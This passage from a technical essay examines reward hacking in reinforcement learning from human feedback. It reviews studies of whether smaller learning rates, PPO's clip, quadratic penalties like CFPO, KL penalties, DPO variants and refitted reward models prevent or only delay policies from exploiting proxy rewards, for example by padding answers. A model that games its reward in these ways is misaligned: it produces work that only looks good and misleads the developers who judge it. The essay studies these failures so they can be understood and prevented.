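The same kind of equation appears in a paper about reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors in the reward merely slow learning down or change where it ends. Their checker either passes or fails a response. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that pass. With p now the probability that the policy gives a wrong response, their law for GRPO is

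change in p per step = −η × (TPR − FPR) / s × [p(1 − p)]²

The bracket is squared because p(1 − p) appears once in the slope, as above, and again when a change in the logit is converted into a change in probability. GRPO divides by s, the standard deviation of the rewards. Only TPR − FPR can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. Wrong responses die out when it is positive and take over when it is negative. When it is zero, the policy has no systematic direction. The exploit in the two-response model is the extreme negative case, since the checker passes every bad answer and fails every good one.

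Rad and colleagues tested the law on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each response, then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. Every run lasted 1,410 steps and used GRPO with a clip range of 0.2, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The researchers ran each setting five times and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved at the first attempt.

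| TPR − FPR | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change follows the sign of TPR − FPR, with almost no movement at zero, but the speeds fit less well. A rough check is to take the base model's average failure rate, 87%, as p for every problem and scale the law to the 8-point gain with a clean checker. This predicts gains of about 4.2 and 1.8 points for the two settings at 0.3, which is close to what happened. But it predicts a loss of only about half a point at −0.1, where the model lost nearly all its ability to solve these problems. Rad and colleagues suggest one possible cause is that a deteriorating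 model writes longer responses that run into the token limit. The training software scores those as zero, which adds false negatives and lowers TPR − FPR further.

The experiment supports the claim that the reward's quality determines the direction of learning. It is weaker evidence that small updates only delay hacking, because Rad and colleagues kept the learning rate and the clip range fixed. They also say that two passes over the data are too few to show where training would end. Random flips are also easier to withstand than a reward model's errors, because they give the policy no pattern to learn, whereas a reward model that overrates padding does so every time.

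Their result on the clip is a mathematical proof for small steps. After a step of size η, every response's probability ratio is 1 plus an amount proportional to η. Weighting the update by that ratio changes it only by an amount proportional to η², which becomes negligible next to the update itself as η shrinks. Once η is far below the clip range ε, no ratio reaches the edge of the range, so the clip has no effect. The proof assumes a fixed ε and fresh responses for every step, and it does not cover a very tight clip combined with large steps or heavy sample reuse.

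With a KL penalty, their law has a single stable equilibrium, at an error rate strictly between 0 and 1. This rate is lower than the starting model's if TPR exceeds FPR and higher if the checker is misleading. Even a tiny KL coefficient β prevents total collapse, but it can't make a misleading checker useful.

In their formula, η multiplies the pull of the reward but not the pull of the penalty, so the resting point depends on η/β, and a lower learning rate would leave the policy closer to its starting point. This holds only for a trainer that pulls the policy back outside the optimiser's step. In PPO-based RLHF the penalty is part of the reward, so the optimiser multiplies the gradient of both by η. As in the two-response model, η cancels and the learning rate does not affect the resting point.

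### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Rad and colleagues analyse a simplified, averaged version of GRPO. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variant of PPO with clipping reaches the best possible policy for the reward it is given.

They start from the fact that PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient, up to sign, as the hinge loss used in classification. Each sampled action is an example to classify, the sign of its advantage is the label, and ε is the margin by which the probability ratio must move in the right direction before the loss reaches zero. They minimise this loss with mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1.

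For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities for each situation, the expected reward converges to the optimum in every situation with probability 1. The proof assumes that training tries every action in every situation infinitely often and that the algorithm knows the true advantages. For policies that are very wide two-layer neural networks, the gap between the optimum and the best policy found so far shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The clip range changes only the constant in front of that rate. It affects how many of the mirror-descent steps in a round have any effect, but not the size of each step.

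Global optimality is less reassuring in RLHF than in a robotics simulator, where the reward is the goal. In RLHF it applies to the proxy reward, as does the trust-region guarantee, so the algorithm moves towards padded answers if they score highest, whatever the clip range.

However, the variant differs considerably from the PPO that trains language models. It updates the policy on actions drawn uniformly at random, which for a language model would mean random tokens. The rate applies to the best policy reached during training, and the final one could be worse. The bound, like the trust-region one, is infinite at γ = 1. Its constants also grow when the optimal policy spends its time in situations that the training policy rarely reaches, as when it relies on an exploit that the starting model almost never writes.

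*Small steps no more* (2025) studies the learning rate in a bandit, a problem in which the algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward. The policy has one logit per option and is trained with plain gradient updates. The paper proves that, if no two options have the same average reward, the policy converges with probability 1 to the option with the highest average at any constant learning rate, however large. As the policy becomes nearly certain of one option, the updates from choosing that option shrink towards zero, so the policy never becomes certain fast enough to stop sampling the others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose options share features.

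If the exploit has the highest average proxy reward, such a policy ends up at the exploit at every learning rate. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it applies only to plain gradient updates. *Small steps no more* describes other update rules that rescale the gradient to learn faster and can settle permanently on a worse option after a few lucky draws. Adam also rescales gradients, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

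Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the analysis closest to practical PPO in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. It includes a critic that learns alongside the policy, reused batches and a limit on the KL divergence within each round. They prove that the gradient of the training objective becomes small on average, down to an error floor, but say that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural PPO.

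One term in that floor is proportional to (1 + 1/ε)². Tightening the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this factor from 36 to 121, so a tight clip might keep the policy from reaching the same end point as well as slow it down. That would count against the view that small updates only delay reward hacking. However, the floor is only an upper bound on the error, and lowering the KL limit along with ε brings it down again.

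A small gradient is also a weak guarantee against exploits. In the two-response model, the slope is about 0.001 both at the start of training, when the exploit is rare, and at the end, when it dominates. A proof that training reaches a nearly flat region therefore doesn't show which of these two states it has reached.

### When a delay is worth having

The argument is about where training would end if it went on long enough. Real runs stop, so a long enough delay can be as good as prevention for the developer who ships the model. InstructGPT's training ran for about 4,000 steps. In the two-response model, the exploit's probability is above 99.9% after 4,000 steps at η = 1. At η = 0.1, the same number of steps raises it only from 0.1% to less than 0.2%.

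The slow run can still improve the model. A useful habit that the starting model already shows 5% of the time, and that earns the same reward as the exploit, passes 50% after about 250 steps at the lower rate. Limiting how far the policy moves favours behaviour that is already common, so if useful habits are more common than exploits at the start, a short, slow run can pick up many of the improvements while learning few exploits.

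Small updates are a poor defence against padding, because models pad their responses from the start of training. An exploit that starts at 1% of responses passes 50% after about 1,080 steps at the lower learning rate (η = 0.1), well within the 4,000-step run. Over the full run, the defence works only against exploits that start below about 0.26%, or one response in 390. In this model, the policy depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so stopping the faster run after 400 steps gives the same policy with a tenth of the responses.

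The law of motion also treats TPR − FPR as constant, although a learned reward model becomes less reliable away from the starting model's answers. A policy could therefore improve at first and then get worse once it reaches a region where TPR − FPR is negative, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Rad and colleagues allow the two rates to change during training in their theory, but not in their experiments. If the sign does flip with distance from the starting model, a run that ends before that point produces a better model than one that ends after it, and small updates help for as long as they keep the run short of it. Developers who keep training because the proxy reward is still rising will pass that point even with small updates.

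Which exploits come up also depends on chance. PPO can directly reinforce only the responses the policy samples, and Rad and colleagues point out that a kind of response with zero starting probability stays at zero under their law. Their runs scored about 160,000 responses each, so an exploit that appeared once in a million responses would have had about a 15% chance of turning up in any one run.

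The learning rate affects what happens after the exploit turns up. In the two-response model, with sampled responses in place of the exact gradient, drawing the exploit once multiplies its odds by about 2.7 at η = 1 and by 1.1 at η = 0.1. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. Under their law, when the checker is misleading, the wrong answer that starts out most common crowds out the rest. The learning rate can therefore affect which exploit takes over as well as when, because a lucky early draw at a high rate could put a different exploit in the lead, possibly one more harmful than padding.

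Small steps reduce the effect of random flukes in training, but they also keep the policy closer to the average path, which doesn't help if that path leads to an exploit. A slow run that makes up for its low learning rate with extra steps is also exposed to more of the reward model's errors. With ten times as many steps, it produces ten times as many responses, and the chance that a one-in-a-million exploit appears at least once rises from about 15% to about 80%.

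## The case that PPO's clip is a faulty limit

Critics of the clip say that limiting how far the policy moves in each round would reduce reward hacking, but that the clip mostly fails to impose that limit. The argument about delay, by contrast, assumes that the clip limits each round and concerns what happens when many limited rounds add up. If the critics are right, disappointing results from a tight clip range are evidence against clipping, but they leave open whether a better limit would work.

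The mathematical complaint is well established. The further claim, that a better limit would mean less reward hacking, has much less evidence behind it.

### Tokens that have left the clip range

Once a token's ratio has passed the clip range in the direction its advantage favours, PPO's objective stops pushing it further but does not pull it back. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the gradient is exactly zero for a token at a ratio of 1.25 and for one at a ratio of 4.

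A single step can move a token's probability ratio outside the clip range. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first step is the same as it would be without the clip. Its length depends on the optimiser and on how steep the objective is, not on ε. They suspect this is why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

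The unclipped first step of each round may also explain why Çağatan and Akgün's 2.8-billion-parameter model kept overoptimising at a clip range of 10⁻⁴. At that setting, almost every favoured token leaves the range after one step and loses its gradient, but Adam makes the length of that step depend mainly on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün didn't test this explanation.

Momentum keeps parameters moving after the gradient falls to zero. At its usual setting, Adam carries 90% of its running average of gradients into the next step. Suppose a round has eight steps, and the gradient is steady through the first step and zero for the remaining seven. Those seven steps still move the parameters in the old direction, as far as about 4.7 full steps would (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷).

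In practice the other gradients don't vanish, and they can push an overshooting token further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that a small enough step moves an already clipped ratio further from 1 whenever

(∇L · ∇ratio) × A > 0

∇L is the direction in which the whole batch moves the parameters, and ∇ratio is the direction that raises this token's ratio. The condition holds when the update from the rest of the batch also pushes the clipped token's ratio further out of range. Suppose "In summary" opens a filler paragraph in two responses, and its ratio has left the range in only one of them. The same parameters produce both openings, so the update that makes the second more likely also raises the ratio of the first.

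Over a million samples from control tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the condition held between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the task. When the product is negative, updates for other samples instead move the clipped token back towards the range.

### Why a bounded ratio does not bound the KL divergence

Even a clip that held every sampled token inside its range would leave the other tokens free. Wang and colleagues prove that, with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence between the previous and the updated policy can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Here is an example with three ways to continue an answer, where the previous policy happened to sample the first:

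| Next step in the answer | Previous policy | Updated policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the answer (sampled) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Add a useful example | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Start a filler paragraph | 0.20 | 0.4999 | 2.50 |

Only the first ratio enters PPO's objective, and it is exactly 1. The KL divergence from the previous policy to the updated one is still about 2.2 nats. If the useful example's probability fell to 10⁻⁸, the divergence would be about 5 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

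RLHF's KL penalty uses the other direction, averaging over the current model's choices. In that direction the divergence stays finite, at 0.46 nats in the table. It can still be large if a once-rare token becomes very likely. If a filler opening rose in probability from one in a million to 0.5 while the sampled token's probability stayed the same, it would contribute about 6.6 nats.

Language models are more exposed to this gap than the small example suggests. Sampled responses to the same prompt soon diverge, so at most positions a batch contains only one sampled token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. However, the theorem is about what the ratio bound allows, and an actual gradient step is unlikely to change the probabilities so unevenly. Raising only one token's logit lowers the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor. The relative probabilities of unsampled tokens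 can change only through parameters they share with tokens sampled elsewhere.

Bounding the ratio on every token would limit the policy much better than PPO's clip does. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the ratios of all tokens in every context stay within the clip range, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most ε. (Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event.) The trust-region guarantee can use that distance in place of the KL divergence. A strict limit of ε = 0.2 on all tokens would also cap the KL divergence from the previous policy at −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The idea behind the clip is therefore sound, but PPO applies it only to sampled tokens, and even there it only removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range.

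### Evidence from simulated robots

Most measurements of these failures come from control tasks, in which a policy learns to move a simulated body. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid and recorded the largest probability ratio every 25 steps. It consistently exceeded 1 + ε, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed well controlled compared with the limit of 0.07 that the older trust-region method imposed.

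The two findings are compatible because a few extreme ratios barely affect an average. This complicates the evidence on reward hacking, because an exploit can begin as a rare behaviour that the average may not reveal.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared standard PPO with a stripped-down version that kept the clip but dropped nine implementation details, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. KL divergence between successive policies rose throughout training in the stripped-down version, but in the standard version it peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions had the same clipped objective, so something other than the clip determined how much the policy moved.

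Wang, He and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost every task they tried, against a nominal limit of 1.2. Sun and colleagues set ε to 0.1 on Ant, a four-legged robot task, and lowered the learning rate steadily from 3×10⁻⁴ to 0. The largest ratio still reached about 4.5 and the smallest about 0.007. The clip also failed to keep the ratios within its range without the falling learning rate, and more passes over each batch made them grow further.

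Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The ratios consistently broke the bound with the usual ten passes over each batch, but stayed inside it with one pass. The ratios of a plain policy-gradient method, which has no clip, also stayed inside the bound.

The one-pass run stayed within the limit but scored worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which trains in the same loop as the policy and so got a tenth as many updates. When they gave the plain method more critic updates, it matched or beat PPO on all the standard tasks they tried. They argue that PPO's advantage comes from better estimates of the expected reward, and that staying inside a trust region has no clear relationship with improvement. This weakens the case that a properly enforced limit would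 produce better policies, though none of these tasks had a learned reward model that the policy could exploit.

The robots' training also used far more gradient steps per batch and a much higher learning rate than RLHF does. A standard control set-up splits 2,048 stored actions into minibatches of 64 and makes ten passes, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of about 3×10⁻⁴. InstructGPT was trained with eight steps per batch, and RLHF learning rates are typically at least a hundred times lower. Ratios therefore have much less opportunity to move far outside the clip range. The low clip fractions in RLHF are consistent with this. In *Back to Basics*, for example, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss. Overshoot matters most to developers who reuse each batch many times.

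### No restraint inside the range

For RLHF, where most tokens stay inside the clip range, a more relevant defect may be that the clip does nothing there. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, make this precise. They write the clipped objective's gradient as that of a KL-penalised objective in which every sample has its own penalty weight. For a token with probability ratio w and advantage A, the penalty changes the advantage that the optimiser acts on to

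A + b / w

where b is the token's weight. The clip corresponds to b = 0 for every token inside the range, and for every token outside it that is moving against its advantage. For a token that has overshot in the favoured direction, b = −w × A. With A = +1 and w = 1.25, b is −1.25 and the effective advantage is 1 − 1.25/1.25 = 0.

The weight therefore jumps from zero to exactly the value that cancels the advantage, and never goes higher. A weight between those values would slow the change in a token's probability ratio as it approached the edge of the range, and a larger weight would pull the ratio back. The identity holds at every gradient step, except when the ratio is exactly on the edge. When Colletti and Holzinger trained both versions on five robot tasks, the learning curves coincided.

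The description of the clip as a KL penalty is algebraically correct, but the weight b is negative for a good token that has overshot. An ordinary KL penalty has a positive weight, so no choice of that weight turns one method into the other.

Colletti and Holzinger's experiments also support the clip. They compared it with the KL penalty from the 2017 PPO paper, which applies one weight to the whole batch. Over five random seeds, the clip reached an average return of 2,193 on Ant, against 16 with a fixed penalty weight and 159 with one that adjusted during training. On the humanoid task, the returns were 660, 342 and 553. All three methods performed about equally on the easier tasks. Colletti and Holzinger suggest that a weight large enough to restrain a few runaway samples over-penalises the rest. The clip leaves those other samples alone, so its lack of restraint inside the range is also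 part of why it learns quickly.

The convergence analysis of PPO by Su and colleagues is consistent with this. It includes the clip, but it keeps the updated policy near the previous one by assuming a separate limit on the average KL divergence within each round. In practice, that limit would come from stopping a round early when the measured divergence gets too high. They add that an uncalibrated check on sampled data doesn't by itself establish the limit.

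In their bound, the KL limit controls both how far the policy moves from the one that generated the batch and how much the clip distorts the gradient. The bound on this distortion grows as the clip range shrinks, unless the KL limit shrinks too. They therefore describe a smaller clip range as "not automatically more conservative".

In a small test problem, the clip was inactive with 16 updates per batch but active with 64. With 64 updates, the clip interfered about five times as much on average when the critic learned too slowly as when it learned faster. The clip depends on the sign of each token's estimated advantage, so a critic that misjudges a token can cause the wrong one to be clipped.

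### Replacing the clip with a quadratic pull

Critics have proposed several repairs. Wang, He and colleagues reverse the objective's slope outside the clip range, so that a token's ratio is pushed back when it overshoots, and use a KL threshold to trigger the reversal. Sun and colleagues remove the clip and instead end the round when the ratios' average distance from 1, measured after each pass, exceeds a threshold. Both teams reported better scores than PPO's on control tasks.

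For language models, the fullest test is *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Çağatan, Akgün and two colleagues. Their method, CFPO, adapts an objective developed for simulated control, and advantage-induced policy alignment had already used a squared loss in RLHF. CFPO maximises

ratio × A − |A| / (2ε) × (ratio − 1)²

The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. For a token with an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2, the two objectives have these slopes:

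| Ratio | Slope under PPO | Slope under CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2.00 | 0 | −4 |

CFPO's slope shrinks steadily inside the clip range, reaches zero at a ratio of 1.2 and turns negative beyond it. The push on a token's ratio therefore weakens as the ratio nears the edge and reverses if it overshoots. Changing PPO to CFPO takes one line of code. CFPO still uses only the ratios of sampled tokens, so it doesn't address the gap in the Truly PPO theorem.

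CFPO's clearest success is with heavy sample reuse. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, using either a clip range of 0.2 or CFPO's quadratic penalty. The two methods performed about equally with two or four passes over each batch. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on a set of 500 problems before training. After training with four passes, it scored 77.4% with the clip and 77.2% with the penalty. With sixteen passes, it scored 8.0% with the clip and 75.8% with the penalty.

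CFPO eventually failed too. On the untuned 7-billion-parameter model, sixteen passes cut accuracy from 55.3% to 20.6%, though the clipped run fell to 0.2%. CFPO also learned some skills more slowly. After two passes per batch, the untuned 1.5-billion model solved 54.8% of school-level word problems, against 67.2% with the clip. The reward came from checking answers, so these collapses are evidence of instability, but not evidence either way about whether a policy exploits a reward model.

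The RLHF experiment does use a learned reward model. The team started from a fine-tuned Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it with RLOO, a critic-free method related to PPO, using two responses per prompt. The learning rate was 5×10⁻⁷. Each round generated 512 responses, and each gradient step used 64. The team took all the settings from a public software library without tuning them and changed only the objective.

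| Measure | Before training | Clipped | CFPO | Clipped, no KL penalty | CFPO, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.52 | 18.17 | 17.08 | 16.39 | 16.08 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.22 | 7.25 | 11.26 | 8.15 | 11.55 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.84 | 7.90 | 7.87 | 7.86 | 8.04 |
| IFEval | 59.59 | 47.00 | 55.64 | 44.12 | 54.20 |
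| Average of six ability tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 | 0.505 | 0.572 |

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a strong model as judge. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

CFPO's raw win rate was about a point lower than the clipped baseline's, but its length-controlled win rate was four points higher. During training, the clipped run's responses grew longer as its reward rose, while CFPO's stayed about the same length. CFPO's IFEval score fell by 4 points, compared with almost 13 for the clipped run, and its average over the six ability tests fell by 4–5%, compared with 12–16%. The clipped run lost most on three tests of science questions and common sense, hardly changed on general knowledge,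 and improved on school mathematics when trained with the usual KL penalty.

### Testing the claim that clipping causes reward hacking

The CFPO paper names clipping as a source of reward hacking and argues that failures such as padding are intrinsic to clipping. But every run used the same reward model, so the incentive to pad was also the same. Changing the objective can only have changed how, and how fast, the policy responded to that incentive.

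CFPO did respond more slowly. Its reward rose in a roughly straight line throughout, whereas the clipped run's climbed quickly and then levelled off. Some of CFPO's advantage could come from having moved less far towards the same exploits, and a clipped run that stopped earlier might have looked much the same. A better test would compare checkpoints with equal proxy reward, or with equal KL divergence from the starting model, but the paper includes neither comparison. It plots KL divergence only between consecutive policies, which doesn't show how far each run ended from its starting point.

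The final scores make it unlikely that CFPO differs from the clipped baseline only by training more slowly. A slower run should have gained less on every measure, but CFPO was close to the baseline on raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench while losing much less on IFEval. Its quadratic penalty also slows the tokens whose ratios have moved most, whereas a lower learning rate slows all tokens. If padding phrases are among the tokens that move most, CFPO would restrain them more than the rest, though the team didn't check which tokens it restrained.

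Judging by AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores, CFPO's answers still owe part of their win rate to length, though less than the clipped run's do. CFPO's raw score of 17.08 is nearly 6 points above its length-controlled score of 11.26, while the gap for the clipped run is about 11 points. Before training, the length-controlled score was the higher of the two. The paper describes CFPO's two scores as consistent with each other and takes this as a sign of genuine quality, but the 6-point gap weakens that claim.

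The baseline also had only a weak defence against reward hacking. Its KL penalty weight was 10⁻⁴, two hundred times smaller than InstructGPT's, so a response 100 nats more likely than under the starting model would lose only 0.01 of reward. Removing the penalty made fairly little difference, as one would expect. The results therefore compare two ways of limiting each round when almost nothing limits total distance from the starting model, and they are weak evidence of how much CFPO would add to a run with an ordinary penalty. The tables give one score per setting, with no spread across random seeds. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the one-point difference in raw win rate is within sampling error, but the four-point difference in the length-controlled rate is probably not.

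It is also unclear whether the clip's known defects caused the difference. In the team's mathematics runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence between consecutive policies was about the same with and without the clip. If overshooting tokens had let the clipped policy move further, the divergence should have been larger with the clip. The team concludes that the important factor is how each objective regularises updates within the range.

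Most importantly for reward hacking, CFPO still measures each change from the previous policy, as the clip does. Its objective is highest for a favoured token when the ratio to that policy is 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the filler paragraph that grew from 1% to 38% in 20 rounds, at a ratio of 1.2 each time, would have matched CFPO's target exactly in every round. A better limit on each round still doesn't limit the whole run, so the argument that the clip only delays reward hacking applies to CFPO too.

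### A clip that fails in image models

A faulty clip and overoptimisation have appeared together in image generators. Flow-matching models turn random noise into a picture in a series of small steps, which are normally deterministic. To train these models with GRPO, developers add a little fresh noise at each step, so that each step counts as an action with a probability. GRPO then clips the probability ratio as usual.

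Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that the ratios in such runs average below 1, so samples with positive advantages rarely reach the upper edge of the clip range. The clip therefore hardly restrains the updates that make favoured images more likely. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold score, image quality and variety fell.

The derivation gives the size of the bias. If an update shifts a step's average output by d standard deviations of that step's noise, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of −d²/2 and a standard deviation of d. With a clip range of 0.2, about 16% of ratios fall above the range and 16% below it when d = 0.2, compared with about 14% above and 81% below when d = 2. The noise differs from step to step, so a single clip range can be far too loose at one stage of generating an image and too tight at another.

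Wang and colleagues correct the log ratio so that it centres on zero and no longer depends on the amount of noise. They also rebalance the gradients across steps. With both changes, the gold score stayed stable at a proxy score comparable to the one at which it had deteriorated under the ordinary method. This comparison at similar proxy scores, which the CFPO study lacks, is the best evidence that repairing a limit can reduce reward hacking as well as slow it down. Because the two changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to the clip alone.

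They attribute the bias to the way image models compute probabilities, which they contrast with the discrete token probabilities of language models. Part of the bias occurs in any model, though, because the average log ratio over samples from the previous policy equals minus the KL divergence. In language models this part is small as long as each round changes the policy only slightly, as it normally does at RLHF's learning rates.

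## The case that the reward model is at fault

Fixing PPO's clipping does not correct the reward model's errors. Some researchers therefore treat update size as secondary and focus on what training maximises.

Those who blame the reward model point out that overoptimisation also appears under methods without a clip, and that PPO runs that collapse with one reward do well with another.

### Overoptimisation without PPO

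The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so there is no clip range or learning rate to lower. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold reward could rise and then fall as n grew.

However, best-of-n optimises only mildly. It makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model, and its KL divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.9 nats at n = 128. In the summarisation tests of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, best-of-n with an ordinary reward model won 28.4% of comparisons with human-written summaries at n = 16 and 34.2% at n = 128, with no sign of a decline.

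DPO, which trains on stored pairs of responses, can move the policy much further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared it with two variants, IPO and SLiC. All three work on the same quantity for each pair:

x = β × [ log( p_current / p_start ) for the preferred response − the same for the rejected response ]

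Here β plays the part of the KL penalty weight, so a lower β allows more drift. The methods differ in the loss they apply to x:

| Method | Loss | Push on a pair once x passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | weakens but never stops |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | stops |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | reverses |

The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 supplied the gold reward by comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Runs with a low β often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing.

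Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF with a separate reward model:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from the fit. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than they support the exact formula. The formula has no term for the learning rate, but the experiment doesn't show that the learning rate is irrelevant, because the team varied β to change the distance.

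DPO has no separate reward model to score new responses, so the cause must lie in the training objective and its data. The loss depends only on the responses in the stored pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest when those two answers are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 0.5 or 0.01. At 0.01, the model gives the third answer 98% of the time, although nobody judged it. In a small artificial task with a single stored comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

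The team also measured how much of the change in a response's log-probability its length could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and in runs with a tighter KL budget, and the team suggests that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. If that also holds for PPO, padding could be one of the first things a restricted policy learns. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation, so the models were also exploiting something else.

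These results show that overoptimisation can occur without PPO's clip. They are weaker support for blaming the reward model, because DPO has no separate reward model to repair.

### Training on one model's answers and scoring another's

During PPO training, the policy moves away from the kind of responses the reward model learned from. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute overoptimisation to this shift. They claim that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

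This argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 tokens and then get worse, but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and reward. If the starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 tokens, the best line slopes upwards. A million more comparisons of such answers would only make the estimate of that slope more precise. Once the policy writes 300-token answers, the best line for its responses slopes downwards, but training still uses the old line.

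If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, the claim would no longer follow. Language models give every response some probability, so unlimited comparisons would eventually cover long answers too. Real datasets are limited, so the problem would remain in practice even with such a reward model.

To correct the reward model without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues refit it to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Each pair's weight is the product of two ratios between the current and starting models' probabilities, which Nguyen and colleagues had applied to DPO's loss. Ackermann and colleagues train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses, refit the reward model and repeat. They also measure the KL penalty against the policy from the end of the previous stage, because the refitted reward model should be most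 accurate there.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a larger reward model to label the data and judge the results. Over three random seeds, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the three-stage method won 73.6%. The refitting added about 19% to the running time.

The separate contributions are less clear. In a comparison with a single seed, the team changed one component at a time:

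| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the critic and optimiser reset between stages | 60.0% |
| PPO, with a new KL reference at each stage | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. That change loosens the limit on total drift, so the KL penalty, as well as errors in the reward, seems to have hurt the ordinary run. Tuning β in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

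The remaining 4.2 points may come from refitting the reward model, but the weights used in the refit were nearly equal. Raw weights vary enormously, so the team raised them to the power 0.001, which meant that a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy kept about 90% of its weight. The distribution-shift explanation is plausible, but this experiment gives only modest evidence that correcting the shift caused the improvement.

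### Updating the reward model during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model in every round. Its method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the language model computes as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. A second loss term spreads the scores of the responses to each prompt further apart. Training changes only the scoring head and the small module that reads the hidden states, which keeps the extra computation low.

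The team tested R2M with GRPO and RLOO rather than PPO. With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. In the Llama run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

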